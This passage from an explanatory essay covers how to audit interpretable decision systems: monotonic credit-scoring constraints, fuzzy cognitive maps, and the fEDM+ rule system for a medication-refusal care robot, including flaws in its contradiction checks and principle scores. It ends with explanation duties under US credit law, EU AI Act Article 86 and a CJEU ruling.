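Designers can fix the direction of each curve in advance, for example by requiring that a longer history of missed payments never improves a credit score. The guarantee then holds for every applicant, and an auditor can confirm it by checking that no curve slopes the wrong way. But fixing directions can hide problems in the data. If Caruana and colleagues had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the algorithm would probably have set its effect to zero, and nobody would have learned that the records reflected better care. A modeller can avoid this by first training the model without the restriction and examining any curves that slope against expectation.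 Some of these will be suppressors, like expressiveness in the pain example, and restricting them would make the model less fair.

### Maps for discussion

If experts drew a map for a discussion, its audit can be modest, because each link has an author who can defend it. The auditor should check whether the participants recognize their views in the map and whether anyone left out a concept they thought important. According to *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, the quality of these maps depends partly on whether people name the concepts alone or in a group, and whether they or a moderator draw the map. The auditor should therefore also record how the map was made.

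A map that is good for discussion can still be a poor way to make decisions. Koutsellis et al. (2022) point out that the simplicity that makes fuzzy cognitive maps easy for non-experts also makes their output depend heavily on the settings. In a workshop, this may even be useful, because people can argue about why two settings give different results. Once a hospital wants to act on the output, the map needs all eight tests, no matter who drew it.

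### Rules with principles attached

Rule-based systems can also make trade-offs explicit. In *fEDM+*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) describe a system with fuzzy rules, where a condition such as "the illness is severe" can be true to a degree. Experts write the rules and label each one with the ethical principles behind it.

The example is a care robot whose patient, a competent adult, refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. It rates her mental condition and the severity of her illness from 0 to 10, derives a risk level from the two ratings, and chooses an action based on that level. One rule sets the risk to medium if the illness is severe and her mental condition is good, and another has the robot try again later if the risk is medium.

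An auditor can tell from these two rules alone that the robot will not simply accept a refusal from a severely ill patient, even if her mental condition is excellent. Finding a comparable fault in METHAD took test cases. Whether the robot's behavior is a fault depends on the policy, since asking again is much milder than treating someone by force. The auditor also needs the separate curves that determine how far a severity of 7 counts as "high".

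Dyoub and Lisi also check the structure of the rules. They convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from conditions to conclusions, and look for missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and duplicates. They check that every principle has at least one rule. They then compare the system with three reference models representing a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board. The comparison showed that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of not taking the medicine and lacked nine rules that the reference models contained. The procedure can reveal faults in the system, as an audit must. But the system's developers carried it out themselves, and they leave comparison with panels of experts to future work.

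Dyoub and Lisi's check for contradictions seems to have missed one. They treat autonomy and non-maleficence as incompatible, and looked for situations in which a rule for each applies at the same time. They found none, but they tested only inputs that belong entirely to one category, such as "high". In a later example, the risk is 63.1%, and the robot supports trying now with a strength of 0.81 and trying later with 0.49. The main rule for trying now is labelled non-maleficence and the main rule for trying later is labelled autonomy, so both appear to apply at once.

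The comparison with stakeholders is also weak because, when a stakeholder expects a single action, the similarity score is just the strength that the system gives to that action. A system that gave full strength to all three actions would get a perfect score from everyone. Dyoub and Lisi also count a decision as valid if at least one stakeholder agrees with both the action and the order of the principles. This helps separate moral disagreement from malfunction, but it does not amount to approval. The patient advocate might agree with one decision and the clinician with the next, so a hospital still has to decide whose view governs which cases.

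### Can a list of principles explain a decision?

fEDM+ also reports how much each principle contributed to an action. The score of principle p for action a is

Score(p, a) = Σ μ_r × CF_r

The sum runs over the rules that led to the action and carry the label p. For each rule r, μ_r is the degree to which its conditions are true, and CF_r is a certainty factor between 0 and 1 that the experts assign to the rule. The rule for trying later has a certainty factor of 0.7 and two labels, beneficence and autonomy. If its condition is true to a degree of 0.7, it adds 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 to the score of each label.

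One objection is that the experts stipulated these labels. If they deleted "autonomy" from the rule, the score for autonomy would drop by 0.49, but the robot would behave exactly as before. Every robot rule labelled non-maleficence is also labelled beneficence, so the report can never show non-maleficence ahead of beneficence, whatever the patient's condition.

The scores also depend on how the experts write the rules. One of the robot's rules makes the risk low if the illness is mild or moderate and the mental condition is good. Suppose a patient's mental condition is entirely good and her illness is half mild and half moderate. If the rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, it adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to autonomy. But Dyoub and Lisi split such rules before checking the structure, which here gives one rule for mild illness and one for moderate. Each would add 0.4, or 0.8 in total, even though the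 conclusion about the risk stays the same if the stronger rule determines it.

The scores are therefore a poor measure of what caused the decision. An auditor can find the cause by changing the facts or removing a rule and running the system again. The labels are still useful as a record of what the experts say each rule is for. If someone gives the label "autonomy" to a rule that makes the robot press a reluctant patient again, the ethics board can ask why.

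Rules are also harder to manage in larger systems, as Dyoub and Lisi acknowledge. Two inputs with three levels each have nine combinations, but twenty such inputs, as many as METHAD has questions, would have about 3.5 billion. Most combinations would not need their own rule, but somebody would have to make sure the general rules handle them properly.

### Legal duties to explain

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people to the specific principal reasons when a lender turns them down. The lender cannot just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

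With a scorecard, the reasons can be found by subtraction. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. If an applicant gets 10 points for payment history and 20 for income, and these people average 35 and 25, then payment history is the main reason, because it is 25 points below the average and income is only 5 below.

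A fuzzy cognitive map doesn't assign points to each factor, so to find the reasons for a decision, a lender would have to run the map with different values or calculate each factor's total influence. A lender who relied on the signs of individual links could give an applicant a false reason, because an indirect route can reverse the effect of a direct link. A list of principles would not help either, because "prudence" is not a specific reason.

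Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act grants a broader right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, it covers decisions that have legal effects or affect a person to a similar degree, if they involve a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organization that uses the system rather than the company that built it, so a bank that buys a trained graph must be able to explain it. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, notes that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

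It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of its rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk, and the duties attached to them, apply only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and a bank could argue that no system in Annex III is high-risk until the classification rules apply. The builder's duty to give the bank the information it needs for an explanation was also postponed.

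European data protection law gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but that telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result may be enough. By that standard, METHAD's 54 weights would not be enough, but a short list of changes that would have reversed the decision might be.

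A patient whose doctors followed METHAD might still have no claim under Article 86. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and a system that advises whether to treat a particular patient does not clearly fall into any of them.
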